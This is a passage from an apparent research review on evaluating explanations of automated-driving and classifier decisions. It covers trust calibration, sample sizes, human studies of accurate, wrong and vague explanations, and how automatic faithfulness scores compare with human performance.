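Questionnaires avoid the interruptions. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes, people rate their understanding of the situation (*U*), the demands on their attention (*D*) and the attention they had to spare (*S*). The score is *U* − (*D* − *S*). But someone who never saw the pedestrian may still rate her understanding highly, because she does not know that she missed anything.

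*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) also used a questionnaire as its measure, in an experiment that comes close to asking people to predict a driving system's failures. Each of 48 drivers in a simulator faced six silent failures, in which the system missed a hazard and gave no warning. One group saw boxes around the objects the system had detected, one saw its planned path, one saw both and one saw neither. The only clue on the display that the driver had to act was a missing box around a pedestrian or a planned path running through her.

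Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness 0.61 points higher than those with no display, on a scale with a maximum of 7. Adding the planned path lowered the rating by 0.45. Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the failures, and the type of display had no significant overall effect on the success rate. The experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so a real benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

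Wang and colleagues found that drivers with higher awareness ratings took over more often, and suggest that the displays work by raising awareness. But drivers filled in the questionnaire after each event, so their ratings may have been influenced by whether they had just avoided or hit a pedestrian. Drivers could also have succeeded by braking at anything suspicious without looking at the display. Comparing how often they took over when the system failed with how often they took over needlessly when it was working properly would reveal this.

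### How many people a test needs

Suppose that people predict a car's actions correctly 70% of the time, and that a researcher wants to know whether an explanation raises this to 80%. Each person makes one prediction. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real), the number of people in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

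= 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290.

The same formula gives the smallest rise that groups of other sizes could reliably detect.

| People per group | Smallest detectable rise from 70% |
|---|---|
| 20 | To almost 100% |
| 60 | To about 90% |
| 290 | To 80% |
| 1,250 | To 75% |

OCTET had 20 people per group, Kenny and colleagues had about 60 if they split their participants evenly, and Wang and colleagues had 12 for each display. Molaei and colleagues planned for 19 per group, which they calculated was enough to detect a large effect. Although 83 people completed their study, the published test statistics correspond to 74 participants. They found that questions added nothing to the written explanation, but a study of this size could have missed a modest benefit.

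Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, though not in proportion, because some people are better at the task than others. OCTET's published result implies that individual scores on its 12 questions had a standard deviation of about 17.3 percentage points. With that spread, detecting a 10-point rise would take

*n* = 2 × 7.84 × (17.3 / 10)² ≈ 47

people per group. This is far more manageable than 290, but still more than twice as many as OCTET had. It was large enough to detect the 17.5-point difference it found, but a study of the same size would probably miss a 10-point one.

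Adding participants to a study does not make up for testing them on too few scenes. If everyone sees the same 12 images, the result may depend on a few that happen to be easy to judge with the explanation. Zemni and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing five different sets of images and randomly assigning participants to them.

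## Measuring trust, comfort and reliance

Researchers measure trust and reliance separately from comprehension because passengers may refuse to ride in a car whose actions they can predict, or feel comfortable enough to sleep in one they don't understand at all. Developers often hope that explanations will raise trust, but higher trust is good only if the car is reliable enough to justify it.

### Asking people and watching what they do

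Most studies use questionnaires. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) used the Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving, which asks people to rate six statements about what they have just seen. One is "I trusted the automation in this situation". Another is that the situation was risky, so the score depends on the road as well as the car.

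Researchers can also ask people whether they would rely on the car or take control. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) used a variant in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, asking 18 people which seat they would choose in an ordinary car, a self-driving car and a self-driving car that explained itself. Anyone can answer such questions, but a wrong answer has no consequences for them.

Observed takeovers are more convincing. Wang and colleagues recorded whether drivers in a simulator intervened when the system missed a pedestrian. But a driver who doesn't intervene may not have been looking, and a passenger in a driverless taxi has no controls to take. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes decision aids, which people can choose to follow case by case, from autonomous cars, which people have to decide whether to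 trust as a whole. A passenger's reliance would show in whether she watches the road, asks the car to pull over or books another ride.

Eye trackers and other sensors record people's reactions without interrupting the ride. These recordings are hard to interpret, since a pupil can widen because of alarm, mental effort, interest or a darker scene.

### Trust that follows reliability

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) distinguishes misuse, which is relying on a system too much, from disuse, which is relying on it too little. An average trust score cannot distinguish appropriate trust from either. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically test calibrated trust by varying the system's trustworthiness and measuring how much people rely on it.

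For a car, this means including some situations that it handles well and others in which it fails. If *R*(cope) is the share of people who leave the car in control when it will cope, and *R*(fail) the share who do so when it will fail, a simple measure is

calibration = *R*(cope) − *R*(fail).

Suppose that a study compares two explanations with no explanation and gets the following results.

| Explanation | *R*(cope) | *R*(fail) | Average reliance | Calibration |
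|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 60% | 20 points |
| A | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10 points |
| B | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50 points |

Explanation A produces the most reliance, so researchers would recommend it if the car always drove well in their study. Yet people who see A are worse at recognising failures than people who see no explanation. Explanation B lowers average reliance, but mostly in situations where people should take over.

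Which explanation is better overall also depends on how often the car fails and what a failure costs. If *q* is the share of situations in which it fails, *L* is the cost of relying on it then, and a needless takeover costs 1, then

average cost = *q* × *R*(fail) × *L* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *R*(cope)).

With one failure in 100 situations and *L* = 1,000, the average cost is 5.3 without an explanation, 8.1 with A and 2.7 with B. If failures are mild (*L* = 10), the costs are 0.35, 0.18 and 0.27, so A is best. A study therefore has to report both reliance figures, because the difference between them is not enough on its own to choose an explanation.

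Evidence from outside driving suggests that something like explanation A is a risk. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people took an explanation as a general sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which explanations helped people better decide when to rely on the AI by showing where and why it might fail.

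### Wrong explanations of good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, kept the driving identical and changed only the explanation. They recruited 232 people across the United States, with an average age of 24, for an online study. Each person watched nine of 27 simulated scenarios, such as a child on a crosswalk or an object falling from a vehicle ahead. The videos lasted 10 to 30 seconds. Each scenario appeared three times with a different explanation each time, and the videos were shuffled so that the scenarios were mixed together. A voice spoke the explanation while the dashboard displayed it. The researchers later dropped three scenarios in which the car had driven imperfectly, for example by speeding, and analysed the other 24.

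After each video, participants rated their comfort in relying on the car, their satisfaction with the explanation and their confidence in the car's driving ability, all from 0 to 10. They also chose between relying on the car and taking control themselves.

| | Accurate | Wrong about why | Wrong about what and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, as the car brakes for a pedestrian | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" |
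| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between the columns was statistically significant, and the order was very consistent across scenarios. Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell even though the driving had not changed.

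Losing confidence in a car after it gives a wrong explanation may be reasonable, though. If one perception system supplies both the explanation and the plan, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make a worse mistake later. A car that announces a merge while braking shows a reasoning-action inconsistency, and Yu and colleagues found such inconsistencies more often in unsafe plans. But in a model like ORION, whose text has little meaningful influence on its trajectory, a wrong sentence would be weaker evidence of bad driving, so the same loss of confidence could be well calibrated for one car and excessive for another.

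Participants seemed to treat the explanation as evidence of what the car might do. Some of the wrongly stated actions would have caused a crash if carried out. These errors lowered confidence in the driving by a further 0.45 points and satisfaction by 0.46. Comfort fell by 0.38, which narrowly missed significance. The choice to rely on the car did not change significantly, perhaps because so few people were already choosing to rely on it.

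Because the car always drove well, every choice to take control counts as under-reliance, and the study could not detect over-reliance. Accurate explanations produced the most appropriate reliance in these videos, but the same reassurance might be harmful if the car were about to hit the pedestrian. Even with accurate explanations, almost two-thirds of the answers favoured taking control.

The design may also have exaggerated the differences, because participants who saw the same clip three times with three different explanations could have guessed what the researchers were interested in. After the study, participants' general trust in autonomous cars had not changed measurably, although two-thirds of the explanations they had received were wrong. They did feel that they understood less about why such cars make decisions. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that developers should deploy accurate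 explanations or possibly none, but the study had no condition without explanations, so its results cannot show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

A more basic limit is that "accurate" meant only that an explanation matched the scene and the car's movement. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, and the errors contradicted things that participants could see. The accurate sentence in the table is almost the same as the one in the earlier brake-light example, and Kaufman and colleagues would have classed it as accurate whichever cue had made the car brake. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would presumably have received the same 4.59 for comfort. The ratings show that people notice explanations that don't match what they see, but not whether they would notice an unfaithful one.

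### Vague explanations and hidden errors

Wrong explanations make people uneasy, so a developer might make explanations too vague to be wrong. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested this approach with 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Each person took three rides of about four minutes and heard spoken explanations throughout.

The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on all three rides. On one ride, the explanations used words broad enough to hide any mistake. They called pedestrians "road users", everything from bicycles to vans "vehicles", and traffic lights "traffic signs", without giving their colour. The other two rides had specific explanations. On one of them, 1 of the 22 explanations was wrong, calling a car a van. On the other, 12 of the 24 were wrong, with mistakes such as describing a green traffic light as switched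 off. Participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7 and pressed a button whenever an explanation or decision made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

| | Vague | Specific, about 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

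Vague explanations offered no benefit over specific explanations that were nearly always right. Compared with specific explanations that were often wrong, they clearly reduced anxiety (*p* = 0.003) and more than halved the number of button presses. They probably also made people feel safer than the often-wrong explanations did. Omeiza and colleagues report no significant difference in perceived safety between these two rides, but the gap was a full point, and the standard follow-up test on their published ranks gives a *p*-value of about 0.02 before correction for three comparisons and 0.065 after it.

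Participants also felt less desire to take over during the vague ride than during the ride with many errors. The study reports a corrected *p*-value of 0.017 for this difference, but the same test on the published ranks gives 0.017 before correction and about 0.05 after it. Participants had no way to take over, so the rating measures their desire to take over rather than a decision to do so.

In the abstract of an earlier version of the study, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) concluded from the same averages that vague explanations hiding perception errors led to lower feelings of safety. The published version instead makes the more defensible claim that vague explanations did not make passengers feel safer than specific ones with few errors.

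One passenger said that general words such as "vehicle" made the car seem to understand its surroundings better, because what it said was correct. The passenger was less anxious because the explanation left out details that could have revealed a mistake. This looks like success on a comfort questionnaire, but it is a failure of calibrated trust if the hidden mistakes can affect the driving, as they could if a car expected a pedestrian to move like a cyclist.

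In the simulator, the car never acted on a false detection, because Omeiza and colleagues added the errors while editing the explanations. Some of the passengers' anxiety was therefore unnecessary, although they had no way to know that. Each kind of explanation also had its own route, so differences between the routes could account for part of the results.

The eye-tracking results show how hard physiological measures are to interpret. Omeiza and colleagues expected anxious passengers to look in different places from a researcher who had taken the same rides while watching the lane ahead and the road users named in the explanations. They found no correlation between anxiety and distance from the researcher's gaze (*r* = −0.07). But the average distance was smallest on the ride with the most errors (3.20, compared with 7.66 on the ride with one error), although the paper's discussion describes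 the opposite pattern. Passengers seem to have watched the road more closely when the explanations were often wrong, and one passenger on that ride wrote that they wanted to look at the buildings but didn't dare. Gaze may therefore be a better sign of monitoring, a form of reduced reliance, than of anxiety.

### More information, more trust and more effort

Avetisyan and colleagues studied how much an explanation should contain. They showed 340 people six short videos in which an automated car did something unexpected, such as stopping before a pedestrian emerged from behind a bus. Participants saw no explanation or one of three levels, as text alone or as text and speech:

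- Level 1 named what the car had detected, such as a running pedestrian.
- Level 2 added what this meant, such as that the pedestrian intended to cross.
- Level 3 added a prediction, such as a 90% risk of hitting the pedestrian.

Trust was highest at level 2, significantly above both other levels and the group with no explanation. The effect was small, with the level of explanation accounting for about 3% of the variation in trust. Mental workload was also highest at level 2, significantly above level 1 and no explanation. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that people worked harder because they were actively interpreting the scene, and trusted the car more as a result.

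Their comprehension test gives this idea little support. They paused each video and asked what was in front of the car, what it meant and what might happen next. People who got any explanation answered better than people who got none, but the three levels did not differ significantly. Level 2 raised trust above level 1, but with no measurable gain in awareness of the road.

Avetisyan and colleagues attribute the lower trust at level 3 to redundant information. People may instead have been alarmed to read about a 90% risk of hitting someone. Whether that alarm was sensible depends on how often the car would really have hit the pedestrian. The car's reliability did not vary across the videos, so there was nothing to compare people's trust with, and the level that produced the most trust is not necessarily the best one.

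*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) measured driving as well as attitudes. Sixty-four students spent about 30 minutes driving a simulated car that braked by itself for sudden hazards. Just before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking" (how), another heard "Obstacle ahead" (why), a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

Drivers preferred being told only why the car was acting. Those who were told both what it was doing and why had the most negative feelings but drove off the edge of the road least often, an average of 1.06 times, compared with 2.81 for those who heard only that the car was braking. Koo and colleagues think that the combined message was too much to process comfortably, while "Car is braking" alone encouraged drivers to leave the responsibility to the car. Choosing a message by drivers' preferences alone would have ruled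 out the one associated with the safest driving.

The result is a useful warning about questionnaires, but it is fragile, partly because each group had only 16 people. Koo and colleagues also measured collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic-light violations and driving time, and found no significant differences. The published test for road-edge excursions corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.011, and correcting for all six measures would raise it to about 0.065. Giving only the reason also made no difference compared with giving no message, so its apparent benefit comes from the comparison with the message "Car is braking".

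These messages worked as hazard warnings for people who were still steering, so better driving is no evidence that the explanations were faithful.

### When to speak and when to stay silent

A correct explanation can still come at a bad moment. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people in the passenger seat of a virtual-reality car. In one set of rides, a recorded voice announced every event immediately. In the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on how important the event was and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. The researchers fixed these choices in advance.

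The selective voice felt much less intrusive, with interruption ratings falling from 3.71 to 2.14 on a seven-point scale. Ratings for appropriate communication rose from 4.50 to 5.09. Usefulness ratings fell from 4.51 to 3.71, entirely because of the events where the voice stayed silent. Delayed messages were rated about as useful as immediate ones.

Average trust was nearly the same, at 4.95 and 4.96, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a change of more than about half a point. However, the selective voice lowered trust from about 5.30 to 5.06 across the three important events but raised it from about 4.59 to 4.86 across the three minor ones. Participants rated their trust in the decision to speak or stay silent, not in the driving, so the result does not show that timing has no effect on reliance.

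One fixed explanation policy is unlikely to suit everyone. The more a participant trusted autonomous cars beforehand, the more the selective voice raised their trust (*r* = 0.72). Some people with low initial trust wanted to hear about a pedestrian they could already see, because the message assured them that the car had noticed her too. In Shen and colleagues' study, people disagreed widely about whether a given driving clip needed an explanation, though they disagreed less about near-crashes.

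That reassurance is justified only to the extent that the voice reflects what the planner is doing. In the simulator, the voice was a recording played on cue. In a real car, a statement about a pedestrian may show that some part of the system has detected her, but it doesn't guarantee that the planner will avoid her. Alpamayo-1.5 named obstacles in its text and still planned to drive into them. An unfaithful explanation could be most misleading for the passengers who most want confirmation.

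Hamid and colleagues also measured participants' pupils while they watched the road. When a pedestrian crossed, pupils widened by 0.16 mm on average if the voice stayed silent and narrowed by 0.06 mm if it spoke. The researchers take this as a sign that passengers kept responding to the event without narration. Silence could equally have made people more worried, or made them work harder to judge whether the car had detected the pedestrian.

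The ratings are noisy. When an emergency vehicle approached, both policies played the same recording at the same moment, but participants rated it 0.56 points more interrupting under the selective policy, which is more than a third of the overall difference in interruption. Perhaps people who had grown used to quiet noticed the voice more.

### Scripts, simulators and real roads

All five experiments used scripted explanations. Kaufman, Avetisyan, Koo, Hamid and their colleagues chose the wording in advance. Omeiza and colleagues started with software, using a separate model to predict the car's action from the scene. When the prediction was wrong, they used a set of rules to generate the explanation from the simulator's records. They then edited the results.

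Scripted explanations let researchers hold the driving constant, give everyone the same words and control exactly how often the explanation is wrong. But a script has no connection to the computation that moves the car, so faithfulness never varies and cannot affect the results. Researchers also choose where scripted errors occur, whereas real models make more errors in some situations than in others. Yu and colleagues, for example, found many errors when a model had to work out which lane was which. If a car also drives worse in those situations, its mistakes in wording are a useful warning, and passengers are right to lose confidence. A study that adds errors to perfect driving removes this connection and may make that loss of confidence look like an overreaction.

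Online videos allow larger samples, with 232 and 340 participants in the two video studies compared with 39 to 64 in the simulator studies. However, someone watching a video feels no braking and risks nothing by choosing to take control. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that such answers may not predict behaviour in a real car. Simulators are more immersive, but only one of the three simulator studies, by Koo and colleagues, let participants control the car. A ride of a few minutes also cannot show how trust changes over months of uneventful commuting, when over-reliance is probably a greater danger than unease.

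On-road evidence is scarcer. *What and When to Explain?* (2023), an on-road evaluation by Kim, Yeo and colleagues, is among the studies that Hamid and colleagues cite as showing that timing changes how people judge automated driving. The most relevant example for calibrated trust is Motional's track test of CW-Net, in which the explanation came from the planner itself and gave one safety driver good reason to be more cautious.

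Testing calibrated trust on a public road would mean letting a car fail near real people. A closed track with a dummy pedestrian and an independent emergency brake would be safer, and a simulator safer still. For example, a test could use a driving model that reacts only to the brake lights of the car ahead. During several ordinary stops, a pedestrian crosses and the car ahead brakes. Half the safety drivers are shown the explanation "a pedestrian is crossing", and the other half are shown "the car ahead is braking". Both explanations are true of the scene, but only the second is faithful to why the model stopped. The researchers then move the dummy onto the crossing with no car ahead and record which drivers brake in time.

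Other drivers would go through the same steps with a model that does brake for pedestrians, to reveal needless takeovers. If the explanations work, drivers will take over from the model that ignores pedestrians but not from the one that brakes for them. A questionnaire after the ordinary stops would show whether the faithful sentence also made drivers less comfortable.

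## Studies that compare automatic scores with human performance

If automatic scores predicted how well people do with an explanation, developers could use them in place of most human studies. Researchers test this by scoring a set of explanations automatically, giving the same explanations to people and checking whether the two results correlate. Most of these studies used photographs, short texts or tables of personal data, so their results are only indirect evidence about driving.

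### Localisation scores and checking a classifier's labels

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. About half saw photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and the rest saw only dogs. Participants saw the classifier's label and confidence for each photograph. Some also saw a heatmap from GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation. Others also saw either three similar training photographs with the same label or a heatmap from a program that highlights whatever stands out in a picture, without using the classifier.

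| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The real heatmaps helped people no more than the unrelated one, which cannot have been faithful to the classifier. Any faithfulness the real heatmaps had therefore helped people little in this task.

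The researchers then compared the heatmaps' localisation scores with people's accuracy on 150 correctly labelled photographs from each set. The highest correlation was 0.22, between intersection over union (IoU) and accuracy for GradCAM on ImageNet, so IoU accounted for about 5% of the variance in accuracy. Pointing game scores for the same heatmaps correlated with accuracy at 0.21. For GradCAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both sets, every correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07.

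This is a fair warning against using localisation scores in place of a human test, but the comparison used only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. The right answer was therefore always "yes", and accuracy measured only how willing people were to accept the label. The correlations don't show whether a well-placed heatmap helps people catch errors, as a safety driver must.

### Deletion scores and learning to predict a model

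*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a harder task. One of its classifiers distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, a shortcut much like braking for brake lights. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. Half the husky and wolf images were ones that the classifier got wrong, so recognizing the animals did not help.

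In the other two tasks, participants had to work out how a classifier distinguished two plant families by their leaves, and why another confused two kinds of fox. Colin and colleagues measured usefulness as the accuracy of people trained with heatmaps divided by the accuracy of a group trained without them. A value above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

| Heatmap method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
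|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Average accuracy on the husky task rose from about 62% to 82% with GradCAM. No method helped on the fox task. Saliency tied for last among the six real methods on huskies and tied for first on leaves, so usefulness depends on the task as well as the method.

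Colin and colleagues found a weak, possibly negative, relationship between deletion scores and usefulness. Some of the methods that did best on deletion were among the least useful. But each task compared only six methods, and a correlation across six points has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The study shows that deletion scores are not a dependable guide to usefulness, but it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

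A better explanation for the failure with foxes, from Colin and colleagues, is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier but not which features of those parts mattered. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know whether the classifier relied on the ears' width or their pointed shape. Similarly, when a driving heatmap highlights the back of the car ahead, the model could be reacting to the brake lights, an indicator or the distance. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap may therefore not let an engineer predict what the model will do next.

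Deletion scores are themselves unreliable, which weakens such comparisons. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) avoids this problem by setting the correctness of heatmap-style explanations to chosen levels, then measuring how well people predict the model's answers. Differences in correctness did not necessarily produce differences in how well people predicted. This result supports the older finding with a stronger method, though it may not extend to written rationales. According to the study, people can also predict well without understanding the model, for example by learning that a certain highlighted shape goes with a certain answer.

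### People recognising what a heatmap reveals

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, showed 62 people and a classifier the same partly hidden pictures of angry or happy faces. They revealed the 5% of pixels ranked highest by one of three explanation methods, then more in steps up to 60%, much as in an insertion test. People consistently did best with Guided Backprop and worst with plain gradients. The classifier's accuracy on the same pictures gave no stable ranking of the methods.

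Biessmann and Refiano conclude that automatic scores do not represent what matters to people. But their participants were trying to recognise a facial expression, not to understand the classifier. A heatmap that traces the mouth and eyes makes the expression easy to recognise, whether or not the classifier used those features. The human results therefore measure how easily people could recognise the expression from the revealed pixels. A faithful heatmap would have scored badly if the classifier had relied on features that people don't use to recognise expressions.

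### Checking people's answers against known causes

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues generated pictures of two kinds of animal made of blocks and changed one attribute at a time to see how a classifier responded, so they knew which attributes were relevant to its answers. Changing the position of the legs reversed its answer 41.7% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the animal's colour and 3.9% for the shape of the blocks. Changing the background reversed 2.6% of answers, but in no consistent direction, so they counted it as irrelevant.

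Sixt and colleagues analysed the answers of 192 of the 240 people who completed the main study. Each person saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

| Explanation | All five attributes | Legs | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 example images, sorted by the classifier's output | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactual images | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
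| Automatically discovered concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The concept explanations highlighted image regions that matched patterns inside the network. People who saw them scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Counterfactual images and sorted examples did not differ significantly overall, although the counterfactuals were better at revealing the two strongest influences.

The counterfactuals also misled some people about the background. Sixt and colleagues made them by running the classifier's calculation in reverse, which ties them unusually closely to the model. But the process slightly changed the background colour, and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this wrongly concluded that the background mattered.

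Sixt and colleagues did not give the explanations an automatic score, so their study cannot show whether such scores correlate with human performance. It does show how to mark people's answers against measured effects on the model, and it provides a baseline that new explanations should have to beat. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, likewise found that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed heatmaps, with exceptions that depended heavily on context. A driving team's baseline could be a simple display of clips sorted by how hard the car braked.

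### Ratings and a model that predicts them

People's ratings are easier to collect than their predictions, but the two may not measure the same thing. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students and two classifiers, one for film reviews and the other for whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. Participants saw an explanation, rated from 1 to 7 how well it showed the reason for the output, and predicted the classifier's output for an altered input.

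Ratings did not predict accuracy. The 95% interval for the effect of raising a rating from 4 to 5 ran from 2.9 points lower accuracy to 5.2 points higher for film reviews, and from 2.6 points lower to 5.3 higher for the income data. Hase and Bansal rightly say that their results do not rule out an association. At the upper limit, raising a rating from 1 to 7 could increase accuracy by about 30 points, which would be a strong relationship. An explanation that combined four methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions for either classifier.

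Researchers have begun to automate ratings of explanations, so it matters what those ratings measure. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected 633,000 ratings from 24 people for the PASTA project. The ratings cover 20 explanation methods, including heatmaps and lists of concepts. The first of six questions was about plausibility: whether the explanation was consistent with how the rater would explain the predicted class.

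The team then built the PASTA-score, which predicts these ratings. It feeds the photograph with its heatmap, or a sentence listing the concepts, into an existing vision-language model. A small network converts the model's output into a rating. The best version had a rank correlation of 0.50 with human answers to the first question on images and methods held out of training. The figure for individual raters was 0.84, but it overstates how well one person's ratings predict another's, because it compares each rater with the most common answer among five people, including the rater's own.

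Kazmierczak and colleagues also report that the PASTA-score matches the ranking of three heatmap methods in an earlier study of human expectations, but their figures show only partial agreement. RISE ranked clearly ahead of GradCAM in the earlier study, whereas GradCAM was very slightly ahead on the PASTA-score. Guided Backprop came last in both. It had been the best method when Biessmann and Refiano asked people to recognise faces, so human measures can disagree with one another as much as with automatic ones.

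Faithfulness had almost no correlation with the human ratings. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured it by altering relevant and irrelevant parts of each image, with four ways of filling the gaps. The largest of 48 correlations was 0.11, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation. For the first question, the rank correlation was 0.08 with black patches and −0.05 with ROAD's more realistic fill, so even its sign depended on the fill. Stability was more closely related to the ratings, which tended to be lower when a little noise in the image changed the heatmap a lot, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.33.

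Using the PASTA-score to choose between existing explanations did no measurable harm. When Kazmierczak and colleagues chose the highest-scoring explanation for each image, average faithfulness was 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all the methods. They also used the score to create new heatmaps by adding it to RISE, which combines random masks according to their effect on the classifier. In simplified form, they weighted each mask by

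*w* = λ × PASTA-score + (1 − λ) × classifier's score.

With λ = 1, the classifier's response no longer counted, and the heatmaps highlighted invented regions and left out others. A developer who trained a car's explanations to earn high passenger ratings would run the same risk.

### Language models as simulated participants

Other researchers automate the prediction task instead of the ratings. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggested simulating users to remove some of the noise in human studies and find out why an explanation fails. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains one stand-in model with explanations and another without them, then measures the difference in how accurately they predict the original model. To justify this method, it cites a positive correlation between simulatability and people's evaluations of usefulness. Hase and Bansal's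 result is a reason not to assume that the correlation holds.

A language model can do the task without special training. It receives examples of another model's outputs, with or without explanations, and predicts the output for new inputs. However, it may be able to give the likely answer without the examples. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) tested this with models that classified text, for example by emotion or, for biographies, by the subject's profession. Half the test items were ones that the classifier had got wrong, so a simulated participant that always gave the true answer would score 50%.

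On several data sets, the language models scored above 70% when given only the task and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. To reach 70%, they must have correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same items were hard for both. Adding explanations usually changed their predictions only slightly.

In one comparison, two methods described the concept "dentist" to the language model. One gave relevant words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and the other gave "scholarship" and "professor". Both scored 0.712 on the set of professions that included dentists. A person who relied on the second description would probably have done worse, so the equal scores suggest that the language model hardly used either description.

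Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" prevents the simulated participant from answering directly, but it creates another shortcut. The researchers added an explanation that only stated each class's original name, for example by linking "Class 0" to "surgeon". It beat every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

The study used language models with up to 15 billion parameters and no extended reasoning, so stronger models might use explanations better. They might also have more knowledge of the task and depend less on the explanations. The researchers recommend including many examples that the classifier gets wrong, using tasks that language models cannot easily solve unaided, and adding an explanation that only reveals the labels, to check whether it scores highest.

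Language models contain a lot of knowledge about driving, so a useful test would consist mostly of scenes in which the driving model does not drive sensibly.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that language models' explanations of their own answers made the models' behaviour easier to predict. The gain was statistically significant for every model tested, but there were exceptions on particular data sets. On Moral Machines, for example, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made its behaviour harder to predict, with a normalised gain of −30% (95% interval −45% to −17%).

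The study treats a gain in prediction as evidence of faithfulness and a loss as evidence of unfaithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* similarly describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model. Under this definition, faithfulness and usefulness for prediction can hardly differ. The definition suits someone who only wants to forecast behaviour, but meeting it does not show whether a driving model's text influenced its trajectory.

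### Why the results disagree

A low correlation between two tests has at least three possible causes. The tests may measure different properties, one of them may measure its property badly, or the explanations may be too similar for a relationship to show.

When an automatic score disagrees with a human rating, the most obvious cause is that the two measure different properties. Raters in the PASTA project could not see inside the classifier, so they could not judge faithfulness. Biessmann and Refiano's participants were reading faces. In both cases, even a perfect automatic test of faithfulness would have disagreed with the human results.

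Poor measurement also pulls correlations towards zero. If the reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that is not random error, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of automatic score × reliability of human score).

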